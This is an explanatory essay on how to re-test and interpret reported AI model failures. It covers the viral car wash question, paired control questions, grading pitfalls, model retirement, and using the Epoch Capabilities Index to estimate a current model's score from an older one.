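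Repeating the original prompts couldn't show whether GPT-4 had memorised the answers or worked them out, because it could write the same thing either way. Testing this would take new prompts of the same kind. Someone in the discussion had reworded a couple of the examples and reported that GPT-4 did just as well, which is some evidence against memorisation, but from very few examples. A better test would have used 15 new prompts alongside the 15 old ones, plus the prompts that GPT-3 had passed.

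### The car wash question as a measurement

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. All four advised walking, which would leave the car at home. The post spread widely as a joke about AI. Several people then tested the question properly, so the case shows what each step of the protocol adds.

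#### Ten tries instead of one

Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company whose software connects customers to many models, gave the question to 53 models. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 chose driving on the first try. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five chose driving every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never.

Repeating the test changed the results for several models. Perplexity's Sonar had passed the first round by arguing that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It then failed all ten repeats with much the same argument. GLM-4.7 failed the first round but passed six of the ten repeats. Newer versions weren't always better. GPT-5 passed seven repeats, while the later GPT-5.2 passed none.

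Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer the same question, and 71.5% of them chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better. Without this control, most readers would probably assume nearly everyone gets it right. But the figure is the share of people who answered correctly, not how often a typical person would. Some people may always notice that the car has to come along and others never, while GPT-5 gave both answers to the identical question.

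Wunderlich concluded that the right answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it. Ten failures per model can't show that, because each model could still have a success rate of up to 26%. The failures also all came from the same configuration.

#### Changing the prompt

One of the 33 was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did much better with another prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked it a version of the question that gave the distance as 100 metres, 20 times in each of six configurations. With no other instructions it was never right. When Jo told it to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result before recommending anything, it was right 17 times. When Jo instead told it about the user's car and where it was parked, it was right six times. With all the additions it was right all 20 times.

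The experiment also nearly failed because of its grading. Jo's first automatic grader searched the answers for the words "walk" and "drive". Most answers discussed both options, so the grader marked them ambiguous and scored every configuration 0%. Reading a few answers by hand is a quick way to catch this kind of mistake.

In the follow-up *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tried the same instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 tries. Chance would rarely produce so large an improvement over the earlier 17 out of 20. But when Jo put the instructions inside the much longer prompt of a job-interview coaching product, the newer model was right in 0 of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The long prompt included an instruction to lead with specifics, which Jo suspects made the model commit to an answer before reasoning.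 In a separate test, the model began its answer by recommending walking and ended it by recommending driving.

Jo also noticed that setting the temperature had switched off Sonnet 4.6's extended thinking. A tester who recorded only the model and the temperature could easily have assumed it was on.

#### Asking a question with the opposite answer

A model can also get the car wash question right because it tends to recommend driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, suggest also asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The car can stay at home then, so walking makes sense. They measure whether a model tells such cases apart with

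S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often it chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when a hidden requirement makes it necessary, and p_R is how often it chooses that option when the requirement is absent. A model that always recommends driving gets every ordinary car wash question right, but its S is 0.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by only a few words. In one pair, the object is either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. They tested ten models, including these four:

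| | Demanding option when necessary (p_A) | Demanding option when unnecessary (p_R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Opus 4.6 scored highest of the ten models on the questions where the requirement applied, but ranked fourth when the other half of the questions was included. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

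The pairs also matter for judging prompts that seem to fix the problem. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a larger set of questions where the requirement always applied, but didn't help it tell the paired cases apart. Jo's 17 out of 20 may have a similar weakness, because Jo tested no version in which walking was right. Claude's answers suggest, though, that the improvement was at least partly real. Claude described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

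The grader also needs checking. When Li and colleagues told a language-model judge about the hidden requirement, it marked nearly every right answer as wrong in the versions where the requirement no longer applied.

#### From one question to a kind of question

Variants also show whether a mistake is specific to one question. Li and colleagues gave 14 models a broader set of questions with hidden requirements, and the car wash mistake turned out to reflect a more general weakness. The models were right 61.5% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, and between 82% and 93% of the time for other kinds of requirement.

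A paper from July 2026 seems to show a much worse problem. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that can't work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with distracting numbers added. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. But Wu and colleagues collected the questions adversarially, using a strong model's answers to guide their rewriting and keeping questions that it failed. They designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often those weaknesses occur in everyday use.

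The second experiment is more useful for someone planning a rerun. It used cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the distracting task, each model gave a sound answer in more than 90% of these cases. A rerun can therefore use the original wording to test how a model handles the trap, and a plainer variant to test whether it has the knowledge to avoid it.

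Wu and colleagues also found that a short warning in the prompt raised scores substantially. But every request in their test is impossible, so a model that had just become more suspicious would also score higher. Adding possible requests, as Li and colleagues did, would show whether the warning also makes models reject sensible ones.

### How a famous question stops working

A later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, put a reworded version of the question to six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and all six got it right. The new version asked whether to walk to the car wash or "take my car", which may hint more strongly than "drive" that the car has to come along. Each model answered only once. One of them, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, searched the web, cited material about the car wash test and named models that had passed, so its success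 shows that it could look up the answer.

Search didn't always help. Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 yards* asked models whether to "walk or drive", as the original question did, but gave the distance in yards. Sonar Pro found a discussion of a 100-metre version and recommended walking. So did 31 of the 48 models that voted, but many of these were old or cheap. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all chose driving. GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.5 were right this time, after failing all ten of Wunderlich's repeats, while GLM-5 was wrong after passing eight. One answer per model is too few to tell whether luck or the new wording caused these reversals.

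In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, researcher Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works because people have discussed it on Reddit: "It's been learned." This may be true of models that developers trained after the question spread, or of products that search the web, but it can't be true of a fixed snapshot that already existed and runs without search. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out in the month the question went viral and passed all ten of Wunderlich's repeats, so it very probably hadn't learned the answer from those posts.

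A model can start answering a famous question correctly without getting better at similar ones. The developer may add the question and its answer to the training data, the model may learn the answer from the many web pages that discuss it, or a search tool may find it during the test. For a model as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, a right answer to the original car wash question is therefore almost no evidence that the model handles such questions well. A wrong answer would be more informative than it was in February, because the model would have failed despite the publicity.

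Comparing the original question with fresh variants can reveal such a fix. Li and colleagues tried variants in which a driver needs fuel from a petrol station 50 metres away or a flat tyre replaced at a shop 80 metres away. If a new model is right on 20 of 20 tries at the original question and on 19 of 20 fresh variants, the weakness has probably gone. If it is right on only 9 of the variants, it may have learned one answer, though the tester should check that the variants aren't simply harder. This could be done by trying them on an older model, trained before the question spread.

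Testers should keep some variants private, because any posted online can end up in the next model's training data. They should also switch off web search if they want to test reasoning. In *The Carwash Test*, a personal log of runs from March to May 2026, the tester used a new chat for every run, recorded the reasoning mode and told Microsoft's Copilot to ignore the web, files and earlier conversations. This kind of instruction is less reliable than turning the tools off, but some products don't offer that choice.

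### When the new model is a cheap one

A rerun can follow most of the protocol and still mislead if it uses the wrong model tier. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers was true or false. They tested the same hypotheses in 2024 and 2025, including those the old model had got right, and asked each question ten times. Accuracy rose only from 76.5% to 80%, and they concluded that generative AI had seen "refinement without revolution".

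However, the 2024 model was GPT-3.5 and the 2025 model was GPT-5 mini, a low-cost version of GPT-5. The comparison fairly describes two inexpensive models a year apart, but it can't show how much the best models had improved. Tiers can differ greatly. On the car wash question, GPT-5 was right in seven of Wunderlich's ten repeats and GPT-5 mini in none. That is only one question, and the full GPT-5 might not have done much better on the hypotheses, but Cicek and colleagues would have had to test it to find out. They say brief trials on other platforms gave similar results, but they report no figures.

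Washington State University's press release about the study, *AI gets a D*, mentions that the researchers used free, commonly available tools, but its headline presents the result as a grade for AI in general.

The 80% score also overstates the model's ability. GPT-5 mini was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research hadn't supported. Even if it was right on all the others, an overall score of 80% means that at most 24% of the 719 hypotheses were unsupported (0.20/0.836). Someone who answered "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%, about the same as GPT-3.5. Cicek and colleagues corrected for guessing by assuming a guesser would score 50%, which gave an adjusted accuracy of 60%. Always answering "true" is a fairer baseline, and GPT-5 mini beat it by at most four points. A set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses would have made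 this obvious, which is why Li and colleagues use pairs.

The study overstates how inconsistent the model was. Cicek and colleagues report that in 2025 GPT-5 mini got more than a quarter of the hypotheses wrong at least once in ten tries. But that figure includes the 13.9% it got wrong all ten times, which is consistent. Its answers varied on only about 13%.

### When the old model no longer exists

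Developers retire old models, often soon after researchers publish work on them. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of these mentions, the developer had retired the model before publication or was due to retire it within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

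OpenAI retired GPT-3 in January 2024, so nobody can now do the control run missing from the dispute between Alexander and Marcus. The company scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for retirement on 23 October 2026 and the original GPT-5 for 11 December. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but such models account for only 12% of the mentions that Wolfrath and colleagues counted. A commercial model still on sale is a reliable control only if the tester can request the same snapshot.

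If the old model's answers survive, a tester can still grade them again. Davis and Marcus published GPT-3's answers from both 2020 and 2022, so someone could remove the dates, shuffle the two sets and ask a new grader to mark them. This would correct for any change in how strictly Davis and Marcus graded, but it couldn't show how often the old model would have answered differently on another try. An open model of about the same age can roughly substitute for the old model. If it does well on questions that other models from that time failed, the new test may be easier than the old one.

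A tester needs the control run only to show that AI has improved. Testing whether a current model can count a guest list takes only that model, enough lists and enough tries. If Astra gets 97 of 100 new lists right, that answers the question even if the chatbot from March is no longer available. The result doesn't show how much better Astra is than that chatbot, because the only record of the chatbot's performance is one screenshot.

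## Estimating current performance without a rerun

Some tests can't be repeated on a current model. An exam board may keep its questions secret, the doctors who graded a chatbot's answers may have moved on, and a trial with 200 patients may cost too much to run twice. A reader can still roughly estimate the current model's score by working out how much stronger it is than the model that failed and how much a difference of that size usually changes a score.

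The estimate requires an old score to start from, such as 20% on 100 questions. A single failure, like the wrong count of vegetarians, isn't enough because it is consistent with almost any success rate. The estimate also covers only what a model does alone. If patients in a trial did badly because they left symptoms out of their messages to the chatbot, an index of model scores can't show whether a stronger model would have asked about them.

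### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The simplest way to compare two models is by their scores on the same test. Models released several years apart often have no useful test in common, because the old model scores near zero on recent tests and the new one scores near 100% on old ones. The ECI solves this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so the other two models can be compared. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index.

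Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model to a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Software estimates every C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. It uses no information about release dates, computing power or companies. Even so, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that estimated capability rose in a roughly straight line over time.

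Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, because C appears in the formula only as C − D. Adding 1,000 to every model's C and every benchmark's D would leave all the expected scores unchanged. The size of a point is also a convention, since doubling every difference and halving every slope would have no effect on expected scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

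When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate.

Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so old scores can shift. Gringras and Salahshoor used 142 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while an older Epoch AI table has 139 for it at its longest thinking setting. Both scores in a comparison should therefore come from the same edition, and this applies to other indexes too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 61 in July 2026. Artificial Analysis lists the later GPT-6 Astra at only 57, but Astra is well ahead of Opus 5 on the ECI, so the tests behind the Artificial Analysis index have presumably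 changed.

### From a gap to an expected score

The odds of a score are the share right divided by the share wrong, so a score of 20% has odds of 0.25. Rearranging the formula shows that the logarithm of the odds equals α(C − D). When two models take the same test, D is the same for both and drops out of the comparison:

log-odds of new score = log-odds of old score + α × gap

A reader therefore doesn't need to know how difficult the test is. The old score already contains that information. Suppose an old model scored 20% and the current one stands 20 points higher. The prediction then depends on the slope:

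| Slope per point | The odds grow by a factor of | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 55 | 93% |

These slopes are assumptions, but estimates for real tests cover much of the same range. Epoch AI estimates a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. With those slopes, the same 20-point gap would raise a score of 20% to 55% on a test like WeirdML and to 94% on one like ARC-AGI. A test has a steep slope when its questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets a model solve most of them. A mixture of easy and very hard questions gives a shallow slope.

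Smaller gaps matter too. The median gap of 10.45 points in published papers would turn 20% into 42% at a slope of 0.1.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. With four options, a guesser scores 25% on average, so a score of 40% corresponds to only (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20% without guessing. At a slope of 0.1, a 20-point gap raises that 20% to 65%, and adding correct guesses back gives a predicted score of 74%.

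The method fails when the old model scored zero. If the old model got none of 50 questions right, its true success rate could be 6% or 0.1%. With a 20-point gap and a slope of 0.1, the predicted rate for the current model is 32% in the first case and less than 1% in the second, a range too wide to be of much use.

### Narrowing the slope

A second model's score on the same test helps, because the slope is the difference between the two models' log-odds divided by the difference between their index scores. If a model 10 points above the first one scored 40%, the slope is about 0.1 and the prediction for the current model is 64%. But on a test of 100 questions, a measured 40% could reflect a true score between about 30% and 50% because of chance alone. Those limits give predictions of 42% and 80%, a range that is narrower than 40% to 93% but still wide. Scores from more models help, especially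 if their index scores are far apart.

The table below applies this to real tests, using scores Epoch AI has published for pairs of earlier models to predict how GPT-5 would do at high reasoning effort. OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice problems for an American school mathematics competition, and FrontierMath is a much harder test written by mathematicians.

| Test | Earlier models and their scores | Slope | Predicted for GPT-5 | Actual |
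|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | GPT-4o 6%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 22% | 0.21 | 82% | 91% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | GPT-4o 6%, o1-mini 45% | 0.41 | 99.6% | 91% |
| FrontierMath | GPT-4.1 6%, o3 10% | 0.07 | 14% | 27% |
| FrontierMath | GPT-4.1 6%, o4-mini 17% | 0.16 | 35% | 27% |

No single pair was very accurate, but on each test the true score lay between the two predictions. The choice of pair mattered because some models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, are unusually good at mathematics for their overall level. Including o1-mini made the slope for the school problems look much steeper. A reader with several old results should try several pairs and keep the lowest and highest slopes. This check is easier than a real forecast because GPT-5's own results helped set the index scores that the calculation uses.

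### How large the gap is now

GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150, came out in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. The frontier therefore gained 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. At the average rate since September 2024, 14 points a year, the frontier would have reached only 167 or 168. If GPT-5 scored 20% on some test, the predicted score for Fable 5.2 is 73%, given the 24-point gap and a slope of 0.1.

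Looking up both models' scores is better than estimating the gap from their release dates. Epoch AI only scores models with at least four benchmark results. For an unscored model that was at the frontier, assuming 14 points a year is a reasonable substitute, but it works poorly for periods when the frontier hardly moved. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

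Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are better to use when the failed task belongs to one of those fields. In July 2026, for example, Claude Opus 5 was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the general index but level with it on the software engineering index.

The index gap between two models also leaves out differences in how testers set them up. In Epoch AI's older data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stands at 136 without thinking and 139 with the most thinking. At a slope of 0.2, those three points would raise a score of 22% to 34%, but on the school mathematics problems the score actually rose to 58%. Gringras and Salahshoor cite similar work by METR, which found that better elicitation made much more difference than a newer model version on some long tasks. If the old test ran without reasoning or tools, an estimate based only on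 the index gap will probably be too low.

### When a cheap model failed

A cheap model released this year may be about as strong as last year's best model. If so, its failure on a recent test is roughly as informative as a failure by that older model would be.

The rate at which costs fall indicates how far back to look. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one example, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

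If a cheap model costs 1/k as much per task as the frontier model, and frontier models used to cost about the same as they do now, the cheap model should resemble the frontier of

ln(k) / ln(13) years ago.

A model at a thirteenth of the cost would be a year behind, and one at 15% of the cost (k = 6.7) would be about nine months behind.

The actual delay can be much shorter. In November 2026, about two months after the first GPT-6 models appeared, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis index at about 15% of the cost per task. Part of the reason may be that costs fall fastest for a score that models have only just reached. Roodman and Bye estimate that costs fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, but even the initial rate would give a delay of five months. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found declines between 9-fold and 900-fold a year,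 depending on the test and the score, so the formula gives only a first guess.

An index score is a more direct guide when the cheap model has one. GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025, scored 144 at high effort in Epoch AI's older data, the same as o3, the frontier model of that spring. A study that tested GPT-5 mini at high effort in September 2025 was therefore testing a model roughly as capable as the best AI of a few months earlier. GPT-5 mini was about 6 points below GPT-5, which puts it about 30 points below Claude Fable 5.2. At a slope of 0.1, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 83% on a test where GPT-5 mini scored 20%.

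### Why equal scores can hide different weaknesses

The cheap model and the old frontier model may still fail at different things. GPT-5 mini and o3 had the same index score, but GPT-5 mini got 20% on FrontierMath and o3 got 10%, so GPT-5 mini must have done worse than o3 on something else. If one of them fails at advanced mathematics, that is poor evidence that the other would fail too, and the same might be true of failures at whatever o3 did better.

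Three models that all scored 138.6 on the index got very different results on the school mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.1 without thinking got 40%, o3-mini got 64% and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash got 73%. At a slope of 0.2, the difference between 40% and 73% corresponds to 7 index points, or half a year of progress at the frontier.

The strongest current models differ in the same way. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same at the top of the index. But when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, Astra's average grade was 65%, 17 points below Fable's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that none of the six met the standard it sets for its employees. On a set of legal assignments, however, Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI chose which results to announce, but the two comparisons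 show that models with similar index scores can perform very differently on particular kinds of work.

A stronger model can be worse than its predecessor in one respect. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a test of factual knowledge, but also answered more often when it was unsure. Its hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, rose by 14 points to 50%. Someone who used the index to predict that the newer model would invent fewer facts would have been wrong.

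Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes the index overstate what those models can do elsewhere. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. An estimate for a task unlike any benchmark is therefore less reliable.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

How far a failure carries over also depends on how much models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had strongly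 correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

These results make a current frontier model's failure fairly good evidence about its rivals. If Claude Fable 5.2 repeatedly gets a question wrong, GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely to get it wrong too. For the same reason, failures by five models on one question shouldn't count as five independent pieces of evidence. The models may have learned the same misconception from similar training text, or the answer key may be wrong.

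The 60% agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that a second model will fail. It is also of little use for a question with two options, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash, because two models that both get it wrong must give the same answer.

An estimate of how a new model will do on an older model's failures should be somewhat lower than its predicted score on the whole test. Suppose the old model got 20 of 100 questions right and the index predicts 65 for the new one. The reader usually wants to know how many of the other 80 the new model would solve. If the two models' errors were unrelated, it would solve 65% of them. If it gets right all 20 that the old model did, it can solve only 45 of the 80, or 56%. The true figure is probably closer to 56%, because models tend to find the same questions hard.

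### Predicting large models from small ones

AI developers face a similar problem when they want to know how a large model will perform before they pay to train it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes predicting GPT-4's results on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

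Outsiders can do something similar without training any models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used benchmark results from about 100 public models. It found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed a smooth S-shaped curve that could be predicted from weaker models' results. This is good support for the logistic formula, at least on tests with many questions and many tested models.

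However, this approach often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Small changes to a test's setup could also change the trend completely.

On long tasks, it is hard to tell from final results alone how close a model is to being useful. If a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right, a model that succeeds at 80% of steps completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. Recording which steps succeeded, as well as the final result, gives a much better basis for a prediction.

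Some trends reverse. In one task in OpenAI's report, models judge whether a bet was sensible when its outcome was unlucky. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, until GPT-4 did much better. A reader who extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse.

### How past forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including his own:

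| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
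| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still underestimated the pace of progress. The exceptions were mostly leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most rightly expected AI to have little effect on employment or growth by now. Todd chose which forecasts to include, so the list isn't a random sample, but many of the misses are far too large for that to explain.

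Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He had expected progress to fall partway back to its slower pace before 2024, and he hadn't seen that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The logistic formula supports this second point, since both steps roughly double the odds. To most users, a model that moves from 2% to 4% has barely improved, but it may be only a few such steps from getting most of the test right.

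The index would have given a better forecast for FrontierMath, but still a low one. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025. At 14 index points a year, the frontier would gain about 15 points by September 2026, which gives a score between 51% and 81% using the two FrontierMath slopes calculated above (0.07 and 0.16). The actual score was 94%. The frontier had in fact gained 19 points once GPT-6 Astra reached 169, but even that gain would have given a range of only 58% to 89%. This method's errors are therefore not always on the optimistic side.

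Except for the one on revenue, the forecasts in the table are about mathematics, programming or long technical tasks, where Karpathy also saw the most dramatic progress. Todd scored no forecasts about tasks like writing a wedding speech or noticing that a guest list includes the same person twice, so his scoring is a weaker reason to expect large gains there.

Even a correct prediction of a model's overall test score can mislead about a single question. A model that scores 65% may always get that question right or always get it wrong, and there is no way to determine which from the index.

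### Stating the estimate as a range

An estimate with a single number looks more certain than it is. A reader can turn the calculation into a range as follows:

1. Take both models' index scores from the same edition, and use a specialised index if one fits the task.
2. Calculate the new score with the lowest and the highest slope that the old results allow. If only one old result exists, use 0.05 and 0.2.
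3. Widen the range by at least 10 percentage points at each end, stopping at 0% and 100%. Epoch AI starts its own calculations from the assumption that scores on a typical benchmark scatter by about that much around the predicted value when it is near 50%.
4. Give the old score, both models and the date along with the range, and say that it assumes the task has improved in step with AI in general.

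If GPT-5 scored 20% on a test in August 2025, the 24-point gap between it and Claude Fable 5.2 implies a score for Claude Fable 5.2 of 45% at the lower slope and 97% at the higher one. After widening that range, a writer could fairly state: "GPT-5 scored 20% on this test in August 2025. If performance on this task has improved along with AI in general, Claude Fable 5.2 would probably score at least 35% and might get nearly everything right."

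That is enough to stop someone from quoting the 20% as the current level of AI, but a hospital that needs a model to be right 95% of the time would have to run a new test. If there is a specific reason to think the weakness persists as models improve, the range should extend down to the old 20%.

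## Judging whether a weakness is lasting

A reader who knows why a model failed can judge much better how long the failure will last. The original screenshot of the wedding guest list doesn't show why the free chatbot miscounted, but suppose the woman asks it to name the vegetarian guests before it counts them. If it names all 19 and still answers 17, its problem is counting, and a few lines of code would fix that immediately. If it names only 17, leaving out the two guests who wrote "vegetarian, but fish is fine", its problem is how it interprets their replies, and code won't help.

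### Finding the cause

To find the cause, a tester changes one thing at a time and checks whether the success rate changes. Six causes are worth checking first:

| Possible cause | Change to try | What usually ends the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text split into tokens | Put hyphens between the letters | Spelling the word out first, or code |
| Missing fact | Supply the fact in the prompt | Web search or newer training data |
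| Too little reasoning, or no tools | Switch on reasoning or code | The new setting |
| Misleading cue in the question | Remove the cue and keep the task | A model that ignores such cues in general |
| Training that rewards guessing | State a penalty for wrong answers | A change in how the developer scores answers |
| Low reliability over long tasks | Give the steps one at a time | Fewer errors per step, or checks between steps |

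Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is the standard example of a tokenization problem. If a model counts correctly when the tester types s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, the way the word is split into tokens probably caused the error. But the hyphens also give the model more tokens to compute with, so the tester should also try the normal spelling with reasoning switched on. A newer model that still reads tokens can avoid the error by writing out the letters first, so finding a permanent cause doesn't show that the failure will last.

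GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole", but answered "Greek" when the place was Athens. It seems to have learned that people speak the language of the place where they grew up, but not that Mykonos is in Greece. Adding that fact to the prompt would test this explanation. The newer GPT-3 in *My Bet* answered "Greek" without help. Weaknesses caused by missing facts are often short-lived, but no model can know about events after its training unless it can search.

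Some failures reflect missing tools or reasoning time. Google's Minerva could multiply two-digit numbers but failed with unfamiliar pairs of four-digit numbers. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) concluded that it had no abstract idea of multiplication. He may have been right about Minerva, but most people can't multiply four-digit numbers in their heads either, and a model that can run code gets the right product with or without an abstract idea of multiplication.

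Misleading cues are harder to isolate. One of Marcus's prompts describes someone leaving their keys in a pub and going home, then ends with "My keys are now". GPT-3 continued with "in my purse". Alexander pointed out that the word "now" suggests the keys have moved. When he asked directly where someone's keys are if they leave them on a table in a bar and go home, the model answered that they were on the table. But when he reworded the story as another unfinished sentence, it answered that the keys would be gone. A proper test would compare many versions of the prompt that differ only in the word "now". Such failures are also hard to predict an end to, because a model that is no longer misled by one cue may still be misled by another.

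Training that rewards guessing may explain why a chatbot invents a court case instead of answering "I don't know". If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, guessing raises a model's expected score even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. A tester can state such a penalty in the prompt. If the model then declines mostly the questions it would have got wrong, it had some usable measure of its own uncertainty. How long this weakness lasts depends on what developers reward, so a more capable model may not guess less. Claude Opus 5, for example, had more knowledge than its predecessor but also guessed more.

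Low reliability is the most likely cause when a model can do every step of a task but rarely finishes the whole task correctly. ShellBench tests agents on everyday errands that involve emails, calendars and receipts, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* (2026) reports that the top model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. This is consistent with a much higher success rate on single runs, since an agent that succeeds 79% of the time on every task would pass all three runs only 49% of the time. Weaknesses like this tend to fade gradually as the error rate falls.

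Turning on a reasoning mode can help with several of these causes at once. If the answer then improves, the tester knows that the failure was avoidable, but not necessarily what caused it.

### The missing-mechanism argument

Some critics believe that many failures have a deeper cause, which better settings and more training won't remove. Their argument goes like this:

1. The failure shows that the model lacks a mechanism the task requires, such as an internal model of how the physical world works.
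2. More training of the same kind can't supply this mechanism.
3. So the model's successors will fail at such tasks too.

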